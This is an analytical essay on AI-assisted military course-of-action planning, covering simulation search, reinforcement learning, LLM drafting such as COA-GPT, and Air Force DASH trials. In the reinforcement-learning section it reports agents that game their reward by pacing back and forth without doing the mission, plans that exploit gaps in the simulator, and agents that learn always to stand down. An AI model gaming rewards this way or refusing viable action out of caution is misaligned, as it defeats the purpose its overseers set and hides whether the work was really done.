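If the enemy's behaviour matters, a planning program can test plans in a simulation. It generates candidates, plays each one through, scores the result, changes the better ones a little and tries again. A staff does the same by hand in the war game, but only for a handful of plans. In *ATP 5-0.2-1*, officers work through an action, reaction and counteraction in each turn, and the leader then rules on what happened. The leader normally estimates losses with a calculator that compares the two sides' combat power, but the guide offers only judgement and experience for assessing effects on the population, terrain and morale. A programmer who automates the turn has to replace that judgement with a rule or leave those effects out.

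The other difficulty is the number of possible plans. COA-GPT's test scenario was small, with 16 friendly units. If each could take any of ten tasks, there would be 10^16 combinations, and a computer running a thousand simulations a second would need more than 300,000 years to try them all. Search programs have to concentrate on plans similar to those that already look promising, so they can miss a good plan that is very different.

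One run per plan is not enough either, since chance affects every engagement. Bagci and colleagues work out that to show with 95 percent confidence that a plan breaks a limit in at most 5 percent of cases, a planner needs at least 59 runs without a single failure. (If the true rate were 5 percent, the chance of 59 clean runs would be 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent.)

A plan can win in the simulator by exploiting whatever the simulator leaves out. Corbett's prototype takes a route that a squad leader has drawn in the Army's map software and walks a simulated squad along it. The simulated soldiers cannot take cover in buildings, send two people ahead to scout the road or call for artillery. Corbett considers the results shallow but useful for estimates such as how long a move will take, which seems right.

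The simulated enemy is often the weakest part of a plan's test. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes many simulators for driving the opponent with a fixed script, which means the plan never faces an enemy that adapts to it. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, 2026) tested the effect of a less passive enemy in 50 small synthetic scenarios. When the enemy chose the best of eight possible replies, the friendly side's win rate dropped from 92 to 82 percent. The scenarios and scores were artificial, so the size of the drop means little outside them, but a plan's success rate clearly depends on how well the simulated enemy is made to respond.

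### Reinforcement learning

A search starts afresh with each mission. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent practises in the simulator beforehand and builds up a policy, which is a rule for what to do in any situation it meets. At each step it observes the state, such as the positions of both sides, takes an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

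G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The method needs a fast simulator, extensive practice and a reward that accurately represents success. It has produced superhuman players of several games, whose fixed rules define the reward.

Corbett trained agents this way on a high-end desktop computer, assuming that a small unit has about six hours to plan. Training ran at 50 times normal speed and finished in under four hours. The rewards rose and levelled off, as they should when an agent has learned something, but the agents had not learned to carry out the mission. The highest-scoring of five versions averaged 8.66 points without killing any enemy soldiers. The only version that recorded a kill averaged 2.04 points, and had trained with some of the casualty points switched off.

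Corbett attributes this behaviour to the agents settling too early on a local optimum, a routine that works better than any small variation on it but worse than something quite different. The scoring may also have contributed. An agent earned 0.002 points per decision for moving closer to the enemy and lost only 0.0008 for moving away, so it could gain points overall by pacing back and forth. If agents made a decision at every step, one that spent a full episode of 5,000 steps approaching the enemy could collect up to 10 points, slightly more than it would get for winning the fight.

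An agent can also carry out its mission and ignore everything else. Bagci and colleagues trained several agents in a commercial wargame simulator, and the one with no constraints earned the highest reward but broke a limit in 44 percent of its test missions. An agent penalized each time it goes near a risky option may instead learn always to stand down, and nobody can then tell from its perfect safety record whether an acceptable plan existed. The team's method confined the agent to plans that had passed a check by a separate risk model, and kept the estimated rate of violations at or below 5 percent in every scenario.

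An earlier agent, which Goecks and Waytowich used for comparison, had to practise in 112,000 simulated battles to master one scenario. New terrain or different forces would normally require training it again. Corbett proposes starting the agent from the human leader's plan and letting it look for improvements, which should avoid much of the early random exploration. Nobody had tested this on the prototype when Corbett wrote.

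### Drafting with a language model

An LLM can draft a plan from a description in seconds, without any practice on the scenario. COA-GPT made this idea well known among military researchers, and its 2024 test is still the one people cite.

Goecks and Waytowich wrote a standing prompt for GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model. The prompt gave the model the role of a commander's assistant, listed the two kinds of order it could issue to a unit, and included a few lines of doctrine on forms of manoeuvre, attack and defence. A second prompt supplied the mission, the terrain and the list of forces. In some runs the model also received a satellite image with the units marked on it. The model returned a name for the plan, a summary and an order for each unit, in a format the simulator could execute directly.

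The COA-GPT template also required the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. A military staff uses these criteria as tests that a plan can fail, but in COA-GPT the model wrote the explanation of why a plan met them as part of the plan.

A person then looked at the plan as arrows on a map, typed a correction in ordinary English and received a new version. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich gave every plan the same two corrections, one redirecting the aircraft and the other regrouping most of the ground units. The test showed that the model could follow instructions, but it was weaker evidence of how the model would work with a commander, who would have reacted to the plan on the screen.

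The researchers tested COA-GPT's plans in a version of StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game, modified so that its units behaved roughly like tanks, infantry and aircraft. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river against 17 enemy units, most of which held fixed positions. A side earned 10 points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its units that was destroyed or retreated over a bridge. Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times.

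Working from text alone and without feedback, COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the reinforcement-learning agents. Corrective feedback raised its scores further and made them more consistent. The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert. However, it lost more of its own units than the agents or the expert did, and it destroyed less of the enemy force than the expert did.

Goecks and Waytowich suspect that the losses came from how the plans were executed. COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, while the expert steered with mouse and keyboard throughout. The expert's result therefore reflects both planning and quick reactions, which makes it a poor standard for judging a plan. The scoring also helped to hide the losses, since trading one unit for one enemy unit did not lower the score. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for LLMs in military decisions, warns that optimising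 purely for casualties or ground gained risks repeating old fallacies about attrition.

GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence of what a current model could do. The typical failures are better evidence because later researchers keep describing them. Huang and colleagues list conflicting orders, plans that use more resources than the force has, physically impossible movements and overconfident assessments. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to draft COAs for a battalion, using scenarios written by senior military professionals. Some of the plans were effective, but the outputs were inconsistent and the model misread data. It also handled graphics badly, which is a serious weakness because military planners work on maps.

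### After COA-GPT

The Army has rebuilt much of COA-GPT, which is now a testbed in which researchers can swap models and other components. It took part in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Leaders can now show what they want by drawing on a shared map, which addresses one of the obvious weaknesses of typing. The laboratory still calls the platform experimental and plans to study how generative AI changes the jobs of planning staffs. Its announcement included no scores from the exercise.

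Huang and colleagues divide planning among several LLM agents instead of asking one model to write the whole plan. One agent looks for routes, another assesses the situation, a third coordinates the units' actions, and a validator checks the hard limits before anything runs. The researchers then test the plan in a simulator against an opponent that predicts where the most important units are heading and moves to stop them. They report 19.4 percent better mission success and 41.7 percent lower operational cost than with a single-step LLM plan. They also found that this opponent suppressed the plans' forces 31.8 percent more than a rule-based one did, revealing weaknesses that the rule-based opponent had not exposed.

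This approach combines two of the methods above. The language model proposes courses of action, and the simulator rejects the bad ones. This is probably the most sensible way available to divide the work, because LLMs are fluent but poor at geometry, which simulators can handle even though they can't propose plans. A human can also do the checking. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) shows students at the college meeting in November 2025 to validate the enemy reactions that an AI had generated for their exercise.

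### An architecture for the whole process

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) go further and propose a technique for every stage of planning. Park is an officer in South Korea's defence ministry, and the other two work at a university and at the state defence research agency. They reject using a single model to turn data directly into a plan, because a commander could not see how it reached its answer.

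The design has two strands. One follows the main steps of the military decision-making process (MDMP), and the other, intelligence preparation of the battlefield, supplies it with information from the continuing study of the ground and the enemy.

| Stage | Technique | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the area and its main features | Simple rules | Park and colleagues see no need for AI here |
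| Analysing terrain and weather | Layers on a digital map | Map layers exist, in military and commercial products; full integration with weather is feasible |
| Estimating enemy positions | Generative model trained on enemy doctrine | Proposal |
| Predicting enemy COAs | The same kind of model as for friendly COAs | Proposal |
| Mission analysis | LLM that extracts tasks and purpose from the higher order | Proposal, using an ability that LLMs already have |
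| COA development | AI generation from routes, forces and enemy positions | Proposal |
| COA analysis | AI war game | Rule-based simulation exists; the AI version is a proposal |
| COA selection | Ranking by chance of success, expected losses and reliability, with explanations | Proposal |

The estimate of enemy positions is the most interesting and most worrying part. Scouts and sensors find only some of an enemy's units. The model would start from a template of how that army usually deploys, fit it to the actual hills and roads, and estimate where the undetected units are. On the map, solid lines would mark observed units and dashed lines would mark inferred ones.

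That is a good convention, and intelligence officers do something similar by hand. But the next stage feeds the whole map into a war game, which can't run without assigning each dashed unit a position. The commander then sees that a plan has, say, a 70 percent chance of success, but the figure doesn't show that it depends on dashed units. An enemy who departs from doctrine would introduce errors into every later stage. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a poor picture of the enemy leads to poor plans, and call for mission analysis to be the most precise stage.

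They are less cautious about COA development and consider current AI advanced enough to generate all possible options once it has the data. Sixteen units allow 10^16 combinations, so "all" can only mean all the options of a few broad types. They leave testing the framework in simulation to future work, so for now it is a careful list of requirements. They also want the commander to keep final authority.

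### Choosing between the plans

Each of these methods can leave a staff with several plans to choose from. The staff usually compares them using the MDMP's comparison matrix, a table of weighted scores. For each plan, the staff multiplies the score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds up the results. Suppose a force has to reach a town that has been cut off, and the staff has scored two plans from 0 to 10, with higher scores better.

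| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 5 |
| Safety of own force | 5 | 7 |
| Safety of civilians | 3 | 8 |

One officer thinks that speed matters most and sets the weights at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

- Plan A: 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 7.0
- Plan B: 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.0 + 1.4 + 1.6 = 6.0

Plan A wins. A second officer prefers 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

- Plan A: 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.7 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 5.4
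- Plan B: 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 1.5 + 2.1 + 3.2 = 6.8

Plan B now wins, and by a wider margin, even though the plans, the ground, the enemy and every score are unchanged. Whoever set the weights made much of the decision, possibly days earlier and without having seen either plan.

Under the first officer's weights, plan A would still beat plan B if it scored 0 for civilian safety instead of 3, because its total would fall only to 6.4. In a weighted sum, enough speed can offset any amount of harm. An officer who thinks some harm is unacceptable at any speed needs a constraint instead, such as a rule that no plan may score below 4 for civilian safety, which would exclude plan A whatever the weights.

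Long before AI, staffs had trouble choosing how much weight to give each criterion when comparing plans. In an example from an *Army Chemical Review* article (2016), officers rank the plans on each criterion, and the plan with the lower weighted total wins. When the most important criterion has a weight of 6, two plans tie at 18, and the staff recommends the one that does better on that criterion. If the weight is reduced to 5, that plan totals 17 and loses to the other, which totals 16. Few officers could explain why a criterion deserves a 6 rather than a 5. In April 2016, the U.S. Army changed its planning manual, *FM 6-0 Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), partly to correct errors in how to weight criteria.

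Who weights the criteria varies. In *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a Marine Corps University planning course, the commander names the criteria before the war game, including tempo, risk, political considerations and friendly casualties. Brender wants risks to the mission always to outweigh risks to the force, but leaves the amount "completely at the planner's discretion". Harm to civilians falls into neither category unless it threatens the mission.

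Software can move the weighting further from the commander, to people who may not see it as a military judgement. Corbett scored the loss of one's own soldier at about 1.1 times the value of an enemy's death. Goecks and Waytowich counted units on both sides equally. Both choices were reasonable for an experiment, but in a fielded system they would be policy. An LLM that recommends a plan has no row of weights to inspect. It will supply one if asked, but nobody can be sure that those weights produced the recommendation.

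With a matrix, at least, a commander can check how far the weights would have to move to change the result. Plan A wins only if speed gets more than about 47 percent of the total weight, assuming the two safety criteria split the rest equally. A commander can challenge that threshold more easily than a score of 7.0 against 6.0.

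## How do machine-made plans compare with those of human staffs?

Few trials have compared a machine's plan with a staff's plan for the same problem. The US Air Force ran the best-known trials, a series of three called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in Las Vegas in 2025. In the third, 97 percent of the best tool's options were workable, compared with 48 percent of the human crews' options. The colonel who ran the experiment has given good reasons to interpret this result cautiously.

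### The DASH experiments

In each round, software companies built tools for one narrow part of the work of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and supporting forces during a fight. The problems were much smaller than planning a campaign or a brigade attack, and a crew could usually deal with one in minutes.

DASH-1, held in April 2025, focused on identifying what a crew could do about an object on the map, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it, and which of those actions the rules allowed. American and Canadian battle managers played through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software from four companies and a team of Air Force programmers. Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the Air Force's own account, that average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded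 to more than twice as many problems as the crews alone and produced three times as many valid solutions.

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said that the machines' errors were "on par with human error". If he meant the error rate, tripling the number of valid solutions also tripled the number of invalid ones. The order of the runs also helped the software, because the crews used it in the second scenario, after practicing on the first. Practice is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain by itself, but it could account for some of it. The Air Force could have separated the two effects by having half the crews start with the software.

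In July, DASH-2 moved on to choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a target. The choices included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers and cyber capabilities as well as aircraft. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said that staff using traditional methods made three options in about 16 minutes, while the tools made ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the tools were 400 times faster per option. Colonel John Ohlund, by then the project's director, gave a much lower figure of sixteen times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Ohlund may have been describing crews using the tools and Claude the tools alone, but neither explained how the Air Force had measured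 speed.

Claude also said that some of the machine-made options would not have worked, though the mistakes were subtle. In an example he gave in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a tool chooses an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can block the sensor's view. Only somebody who knows both the weapon and the forecast will reject such an option. Claude blamed the short schedule, which gave the companies only two weeks to write their code.

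In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley said the software was about as accurate as humans. This is compatible with what Claude said, because crews make mistakes too. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, some 90 of those 300 would be invalid. But no battle manager will read 300 options, so the validity of the top two or three matters more. Neither Henley nor Ohlund gave a validity rate for those.

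DASH-3 followed in September, with British crews as well as American and Canadian ones. The task was now to generate courses of action (COAs), sometimes for unusual problems such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. A COA here was a package for one such task, for example a bomber's route with its tankers, intelligence support and cyber support. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that human crews typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the options from the best of them were viable and tactically valid.

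Ohlund set out the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training because it wants battle managers who can combine forces from the air, land, sea, space and cyberspace. Most participants had trained for air operations. Some were fairly junior, including an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had an hour for the problems, and the organisers kept them under pressure on purpose.

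The crews also had to work without the classified networks and performance data they normally use. Getting new software approved for those networks can take months, so the Air Force substituted unclassified approximations, which were new to the software too. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered what they had read, which Ohlund said the computer does not do.

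But developers at the company behind the 97 percent figure had first put all the briefing's data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for the software. In effect, a team of engineers had studied and reorganised the material before the timing began.

Ohlund added that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save 18 minutes.

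Another limitation was that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, during DASH-3. However, the software's mistake in Claude's example from DASH-2 involved weather, and DASH-3 could not properly test whether the developers had fixed that kind of mistake.

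DASH-3 is still good evidence that software can apply 20 pages of new data faster and more accurately than stressed people who have only just read them. Real staffs do sometimes face unfamiliar problems in a hurry. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how software compares with an experienced staff working on its usual kind of problem with its own data.

### What a fair comparison would need

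The Army had a better-designed comparison more than twenty years ago. It tested the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), a program that expanded a commander's rough plan, given as a sketch and a short statement, into as many as 500 detailed actions. CADET also estimated enemy reactions, losses and supplies, using knowledge about tactics that its developers had entered. The whole process took about 20 seconds on a laptop. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) describe how they compared CADET's plans with those of human staffs for five brigade-sized attacks taken from Army exercises.

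A retired officer first edited CADET's plans, changing no more than 2 to 3 percent of the entries. The researchers then made a disguised copy of every plan. They tidied the spelling and abbreviations in the human plans to make them look computer-made, and added spelling mistakes to CADET's to make them look handmade. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded the plans from 1 to 10 without knowing how each was produced. No judge saw two plans for the same scenario.

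Judges gave the human plans an average grade of 4.4 and those made with the CADET software 4.2. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 hours of work, excluding the time to enter the commander's sketch, while the human plans took around 16 person-hours each, according to *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016). The software therefore cut the labour about 40-fold. The judges disagreed so widely that, with only 36 gradings, the test could easily have missed a true difference of one point either way. The main idea of the attack also came from the commander's sketch, not from CADET. Even so, software had roughly matched staffs at filling in the details of a plan long before LLMs existed.

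Some judges strongly disliked CADET's plans because they were so detailed. They seemed to assume that staff officers had wasted time on the detail, and might have been more forgiving had they known that a laptop had produced it in seconds. Other judges might have marked a plan down if they had known it came from a machine. Hiding the source prevents both effects. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the evaluators in DASH-3 knew which options were machine-made.

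Equal preparation is harder to arrange. A fair version of DASH-3 would either count the engineers' hours or give the crews the same cleaned-up data, perhaps with a day to study it. It would also include some problems the crews had trained for. If the software still outperformed the crews on those problems, the result would be far more impressive.

The 97 percent is also the best tool's score, while the 48 percent is typical of human crews. Picking the best of several results exaggerates quality even when all the tools are equally good. If six tools each had an 80 percent chance of producing a workable plan and were tested on 30 plans each, the top score would average about 89 percent through luck alone. Luck on that scale can't explain a gap of 49 points, but the other tools may have done much worse than the best one. A headquarters buying a tool therefore needs to know the average and spread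 of the scores. A comparison between the best tool and the best crew would also be useful.

Armed forces want people to work with these tools, so a trial should test people alone, software alone and the two together. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH-3, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that made a good foundation. If an officer can turn such a draft into a sound plan in five minutes, the combination may do better than either the crew or the software alone. But an officer may also approve the draft without fixing it, or make a good plan worse.

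Kott and colleagues report an early comparison in which a team of eight officers at Fort Leavenworth planned by hand and another eight planned with CADET and other aids. The second team finished much faster, with work of comparable quality. But only one team used each method, so a couple of unusually good officers could have decided the outcome.

A plan that an expert considers viable may still lose. Testing this requires playing the plan many times against an opponent who is trying to defeat it, as the COA-GPT researchers did in a modified version of StarCraft II. CADET's judges graded plans on paper, and the published DASH-3 percentages also measure viability.

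Many tests of military LLMs meet none of these conditions. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated three models' answers to five questions about tactics. The models' average ratings ranged from 4 to 4.67 out of 5 on the question about the advantage of flying as a pair. No pilot wrote answers for comparison, so the ratings can't show whether the models did better or worse than another pilot would have.

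### Army trials and later rounds

The US Army Command and General Staff College has compared people and LLMs on mission analysis, the second step of the MDMP. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a staff of 14 students who worked mostly by hand and a pair who built LLM agents on Vantage, a Palantir platform. The staff took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents, or roughly 70 person-hours against 4.

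The trial rated the two agents' briefing by how closely it matched the students', with 100 percent meaning an exact match. It scored 60 percent, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, because the agents could describe an obstacle map but not draw it. This is an odd way to compare quality, since it treats the students' work as perfect and deducts points for any improvement. According to the article, the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. The agents also left out some elements, such as risk assessments, because of gaps in their instructions. The gaps would be easy to fix, but omitting risk assessments is serious in a process whose main purpose, in Barton's view, is to reduce risk. The agents ran on equivalents of GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, so newer ones would probably draw maps better and leave out less.

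In November 2025, 32 officers at the same college played a war game about restoring access to the sea in the Indo-Pacific, with an LLM as referee. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal, reports that two groups of 16 completed nine turns "in total" in under three hours, while teams working by hand managed no more than two. It describes this as a five-fold gain. If the two groups played separately, however, each completed only four or five turns, and the gain per group was closer to two- or three-fold.

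The model was useful for more than speed. In the sixth turn it identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply officers had missed. But it also underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once, and the officers had to correct its optimistic estimates of losses. The authors argue that hundreds of random variations within each turn made the nine turns equivalent to 900 played by hand. This is hard to accept because every variation relied on the same model's assumptions, some of which were wrong. The authors were instructors and students at the college, including several members of the two groups, and they want the whole Army to adopt the method.

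In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three DASH tasks in an experiment called MASH. One company's tool identified possible actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's built the COAs. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier. With the tools, Sochia said, the team could do five or six. Finished taskings are a better measure than options per second because they reflect the combined work of people and software. But this is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, with no error rate. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund spoke only of "initial trends" because the analysis was not finished.

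*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported in September 2026 on another completed DASH round. This time a Space Force officer led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running. Software recorded how the crew performed with and without the companies' tools, so the Air Force has figures to compare, but *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) does not include them. Ohlund said the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those are closer to what commanders face, but evaluators will find it harder to agree on which options are valid.

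The Marine Corps has published a figure for a narrower task, keeping aircraft and rockets out of each other's way. In an exercise with the Army and Navy between 3 and 20 March 2026 (U.S. Marine Corps, *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time*, 2026), the time required fell by up to 80 percent because the three services shared the flight paths of HIMARS rockets digitally, ExecutiveGov reports. The exercise used AI tools, including the Maven Smart System, but much of this gain may have come from connecting systems that had been separate.

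### What planners say about drafting with LLMs

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, three captains from the 101st Airborne Division describe using AI throughout a brigade exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. In the most successful use, the lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while other officers added details and software transcribed the conversation. An AI tool turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format within half an hour. Staffs normally spend hours on this writing, and some of what the commander meant can get lost in the process.

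The brigade's planner, commander and operations officer worked out the courses of action themselves rather than asking the software for them, and the captains consider this the most important finding of the exercise. The brigade then used an AI tool to criticise the result by generating awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. This experience supports using an LLM for clerical work and criticism, but it doesn't show how good the tool's own plans would have been.

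The drafts contained mistakes that could have killed people. The captains list wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order, invented names for control measures (the lines and areas that coordinate units on a map) and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, all in polished military prose. The section chiefs caught these errors because they did not assume the drafts were correct. The captains can report only the errors that somebody found, and no second brigade planned by hand for comparison.

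Officers may most want help with unfamiliar subjects, where checking is hardest. War on the Rocks reports that students at the Marine Corps' staff college knew that LLMs make things up and, for that reason, were more likely to use one outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener on the tool when playing a supply or information planner than when planning artillery. He expected it to be better at the basics of another field than at the advanced parts of his own. That is sensible, but he was also less likely to notice an error in a supply plan.

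In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026), Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, describes using LLMs, mostly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on Maven, in a real campaign-planning effort. The models quickly produced well-organised plans with balanced objectives and complete lists of tasks. He worries that such plans, even with no factual errors, could look finished before anyone had decided what mattered most.

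Suppose a draft plan gives four objectives equal space, each with its own tasks and measures of progress. It reads well, and every section of the staff can find its own work in it. But if two objectives need the same air-defence battery, the draft doesn't specify which should have it. The commander has to make that choice, and the tidy layout makes it easier to overlook. Denzel says he has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

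Denzel acknowledges that staffs wrote evasive plans long before they had LLMs, but he thinks slow drafting used to force planners to dwell on the hard parts. His evidence comes from one headquarters, with no comparison group, so it can't show how common evasive plans are. But it does expose a gap in the trials, where a plan that avoids the main choice could still score well for viability, completeness or resemblance to a human briefing.

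Denzel's team found a better use for the drafts. US Forces Japan has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, under different authorities. The planners had the models describe the command's purpose in several ways. Each description was neat and defensible, but each worked only by putting one role above another. Because new versions took so little effort to produce, the team could compare where they failed, and it concluded that no single description would fit. It advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. Denzel wants staffs to show commanders these failures alongside the drafts, and he thinks staffs should take more time to look for them as the software writes faster.

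## Does a faster decision cycle give a military advantage?

Denzel wanted planners to use the time software saves to look for weaknesses in their plans. Many military leaders would rather use it to act sooner. They argue that a force with a faster OODA loop than its enemy can control the course of a fight. That is plainly true in some situations, such as stopping an incoming missile. It is much less certain for a headquarters planning several days ahead, and a faster cycle could endanger both sides in a conflict between nuclear-armed states.

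### The case for speed

Suppose a brigade is about to cross a river, and the enemy needs six hours to detect the preparations, work out what they mean and move its reserve to the crossing point. If the brigade can switch to another crossing in three hours, the reserve will arrive at the wrong place. In Boyd's terms, the brigade has got inside the enemy's decision cycle. The advantage can grow, because each late move leaves the enemy in a worse position for the next one.

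Speed also matters when a target is exposed only briefly. If a missile launcher stays in place for 10 minutes after firing and a headquarters takes 15 minutes to find it, approve a strike and hit it, the strike will come too late. Cutting that time to 8 minutes makes the strike possible. A headquarters that went from 60 minutes to 30 would still miss the launcher, and one that went from 8 to 4 would mainly gain a margin for delays. The average speed-up is therefore a poor measure of how many more targets a force could hit.

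For some weapons, a person cannot take part in each decision. White (2026), deputy director of the Center for Strategic Leadership at the US Army War College, cites Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome, air-defence systems that predict where an incoming threat will be and fire at it automatically under conditions people set in advance. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, applies the same reasoning to warfare in general. It argues that the cycle runs at human speed as long as a human makes the decision, and that America's adversaries are moving to machine speed faster than America is.

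The claim about adversaries is hard to check because most public accounts of Chinese systems concern research. It still matters, because a military that waited for proof might be too late to catch up. The US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told its leaders in its January AI strategy that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". However, much of the strategy concerns how quickly the department buys, installs and updates software, and a force that adopts a new model quickly can still use it to plan carefully.

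### Bottlenecks and checking time

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). How much this shortens the decision cycle depends on how much of the cycle was spent producing options.

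In a hypothetical case, a headquarters needs 72 hours to plan an operation and spends 24 of them developing and comparing courses of action. Software cuts those 24 hours by 90 percent, to 2.4.

- Before: 24 + 48 = 72 hours
- After: 2.4 + 48 = 50.4 hours

The cycle is now 72 ÷ 50.4, or about 1.4 times as fast. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes this limit. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Here p is one third and s is 10. Even if software produced and compared the options instantly, the other work would still take 48 hours, and the cycle would be only 1.5 times as fast.

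Someone also has to check the software's output. In DASH-2, staff took about 16 minutes to write three options, while the tools produced ten options in seconds. If an officer needs three minutes to check each machine-made option, checking all ten takes 30 minutes, nearly twice as long as the staff took to write three. To finish within 16 minutes, the officer could spend at most about 95 seconds on each.

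This comparison is slightly biased against the software. The staff's options also need checking, which at the same rate would bring the staff's total to 25 minutes. The officer could also check only the tool's three best options, in nine minutes, provided that the tool ranks them well. Software can speed up other parts of planning too, as the 101st Airborne's planners found when software drafted an order from a conversation. If it halved the other 48 hours in the invented example, the cycle would fall to 26.4 hours and be 2.7 times as fast. But some of those hours are spent on scouts driving to a ridge, units refuelling and subordinate leaders reading their orders, which planning software does not speed up.

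A headquarters can also use the savings for purposes other than attacking earlier. By a long-standing US Army rule of thumb, a headquarters should take no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinates. Another 20 hours would give them more time to rehearse. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) favor smaller headquarters, which can disperse more easily and give off fewer radio signals for the enemy to find. They also warn that a small staff may not cope with losing a section chief or its network. In a long war, improving a headquarters' chances of survival may matter more than issuing its order a day earlier.

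### Does the loop fit a campaign?

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, objects to how armed forces use Boyd's loop to explain what AI is for. Boyd started from a duel between pilots, in which one person decides for each side. A campaign involves many people working through interdependent loops of different lengths. Daniels doubts that the model still helps at that scale, where more can go wrong and a rushed decision can spread the effects of bad intelligence.

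Boyd partly answered this himself. In a 1987 briefing he said that cycles take longer at higher levels of an organisation, and that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must fit within "the larger and slower rhythm of the higher levels" or the whole loses its cohesion. This is a better defence of Boyd than of people who cite him to justify speeding up every headquarters. If a division changes its plan every two hours and its brigades need six hours to carry out a change, the brigades will keep abandoning moves before they finish them.

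Daniels also argues that people who talk of outpacing the enemy's decision loop may wrongly assume that the enemy thinks as they do. A guerrilla leader who plans to outlast a foreign army is not trying to make decisions faster than that army. Faster strikes by the army may even help the leader if they bring in recruits for the guerrillas.

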